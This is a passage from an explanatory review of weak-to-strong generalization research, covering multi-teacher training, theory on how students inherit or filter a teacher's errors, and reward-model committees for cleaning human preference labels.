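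A teacher can also have to label data unlike anything it was trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, had a teacher trained on ordinary photographs label corrupted ones. For 11 of 19 types of corruption, the student ended up worse than its teacher. Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers. The student first trains on examples where they all agree, then learns how much weight to give each teacher as training continues. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, without being told which one that was. In a test closer to RLHF, teachers trained on judgements of helpfulness judged harmlessness, and RAVEN beat the best alternative by 33%.

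RAVEN works when the teachers make different mistakes. They did here because they started from different random seeds or used different designs and data. If every teacher prefers the longer answer, they agree on the examples that reflect this preference, and the student learns it before anything else.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a more general account. They study students that learn in a linear way, for instance by fitting a weighted sum to a fixed set of features. In the simplest case,

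student's error = error with correct labels + the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent

A student model trained on a teacher's weak labels filters out the part of the teacher's error that it can't represent. In one example, a teacher with a squared error of 5 leads to a student with an error of either 3 or 6. This happens, for instance, if the teacher's error consists of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, the student can represent only one of the two directions, and the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels. If the student can represent only the direction with the error of 1, its total error is 3, which is better than the teacher's. If it can represent only the direction with the error of 4, its total is 6, which is worse, even though the teacher is equally accurate in both cases.

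Length, confidence and agreement with the user are easy for a language model to represent, so this account predicts that a student will inherit human evaluators' preferences for them in full and filter out only error that looks like noise in its own representation. Two other theoretical papers reach similar conclusions. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that a student trained to match a biased teacher can keep the bias even with abundant data. According to *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a student can remove a weak teacher's noise, but the teacher's structural blind spots cap the student's performance.

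Large students can represent almost anything, including their teachers' errors, so it is not obvious why they ever improve on their teachers. Limits on training may be part of the answer. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows for linear models that a student can outperform an equally capable teacher if it learns from a moderate number of the teacher's labels. With too few labels it learns little, and with too many it can also learn the teacher's noise. The paper cites a large study of language models in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. Collecting more feedback, the usual remedy for random error, can therefore make a student copy its teacher more closely.

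Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can show which case holds. They construct two situations in which the teachers give identical labels and the students make identical predictions, but learning from the first teacher makes the student worse in one and much better in the other. A few correct labels are enough to tell the two apart. The number required depends mainly on how many directions remain open for combining the teachers, not on the size of the student. With five teachers there are at most four, so even a very large student would need only a modest number of correct labels. The proofs cover linear students and the experiments are synthetic, so the result suggests what a large language model might inherit but does not measure it.

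### Small models' mistakes and people's mistakes

How far these experiments apply to human feedback depends on whether small models err the way people do, which Burns and colleagues doubted. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human text, but pretraining doesn't teach a large model to predict a particular small model's errors. In the experiments, larger students agreed less with their teachers, perhaps because those errors were harder to imitate. With human teachers, more capable students could instead agree more, because they would be better at predicting people's mistakes and could more easily fit flawed labels by imitating the evaluator. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that current results may be too optimistic.

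A 0.5-billion-parameter model gets many comparisons wrong because it can't understand them, and a better model can treat many of those errors as noise. Human errors, by contrast, have causes that thousands of books and forum posts describe, such as trusting a confident speaker.

Burns and colleagues mention a second difference. The student's pretraining text probably included people discussing many of the test tasks in some form, such as simple science questions, whereas nobody has written down the answers to tasks that exceed human ability. They did find some improvement when an image model had to use a skill it had never seen described in words or labels, which suggests that prior exposure is not essential.

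Preference data are closer to the intended use. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) tested four training methods on two datasets of human preferences and looked for cases where the strong model became confidently wrong in the weak model's blind spots. Variance in the strong model's predictions was a useful early warning. It would be less useful for detecting a bias the model had learned thoroughly, because the model's wrong predictions would then be stable.

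A more direct test would use people as the weak teachers. Burns and colleagues suggest asking people to label examples outside their expertise, where experts could supply the correct answers. If a student trained on those labels still recovered most of the gap, that would be much stronger evidence than a result from another pair of Qwen models.

### When reward models clean human labels

Some researchers have already used models' judgements to correct people's. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the votes of a committee of eight highly ranked reward models with the human choices in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. All eight models disagreed with the human choice in 7% of comparisons, and between five and seven disagreed in a further 19%.

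The researchers then had three new evaluators judge 160 of the comparisons again and explain their reasoning. They examined the cases where the whole committee and most of the new evaluators rejected the original label. In 64% of these, the original evaluator seemed to have made a plain mistake. For example, when a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the evaluator preferred a response that advised talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs over one that suggested a bed and some toys.

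Other disagreements had different causes, so the cleaning method treats them differently. It reverses a label when all eight reward models contradict it. It removes harmlessness comparisons on which most of the models disagree with the human, because both responses in these pairs were often bad. It keeps the rest, including disagreements that seem to be matters of taste. On 77 of 100 prompts, a Llama model trained on the cleaned data did at least as well as one trained on the original data.

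The method clearly finds careless errors, but it is doubtful that it can find systematic ones. Reward models learn from human judgements, or from the judgements of language models that people have trained, so they may share the evaluators' biases. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 1,000 comparisons and evaluators choose it in 300. If the committee unanimously prefers the longer answer in half of these pairs, and never unanimously prefers the shorter one, the method will reverse about 150 of the correct labels and none of the wrong ones. The share of correct labels falls from 30% to 15%, even though the cleaned data look more consistent.

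The evaluation would not have revealed such a failure. In one test, GPT-4o judged the 100 prompts, and in another, a ninth reward model scored the responses. In a third, a model trained on the cleaned data predicted 83% of its test labels, compared with 72% for the original data. But removing disagreement with reward models would make labels easier for a model to predict whether or not they became more accurate. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may differ from people's true preferences. They hope that using eight of them limits individual biases, but as with other ensembles, this does not remove the biases the models share.

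They also suggest using the committee more cautiously, by sending a label back to the evaluator when every reward model contradicts it. The evaluator in the dog example would probably notice the mistake at once. To correct a bias towards length or confidence, the evaluator would need something the first review lacked, such as more time, a source to consult or a program that checks the answer.
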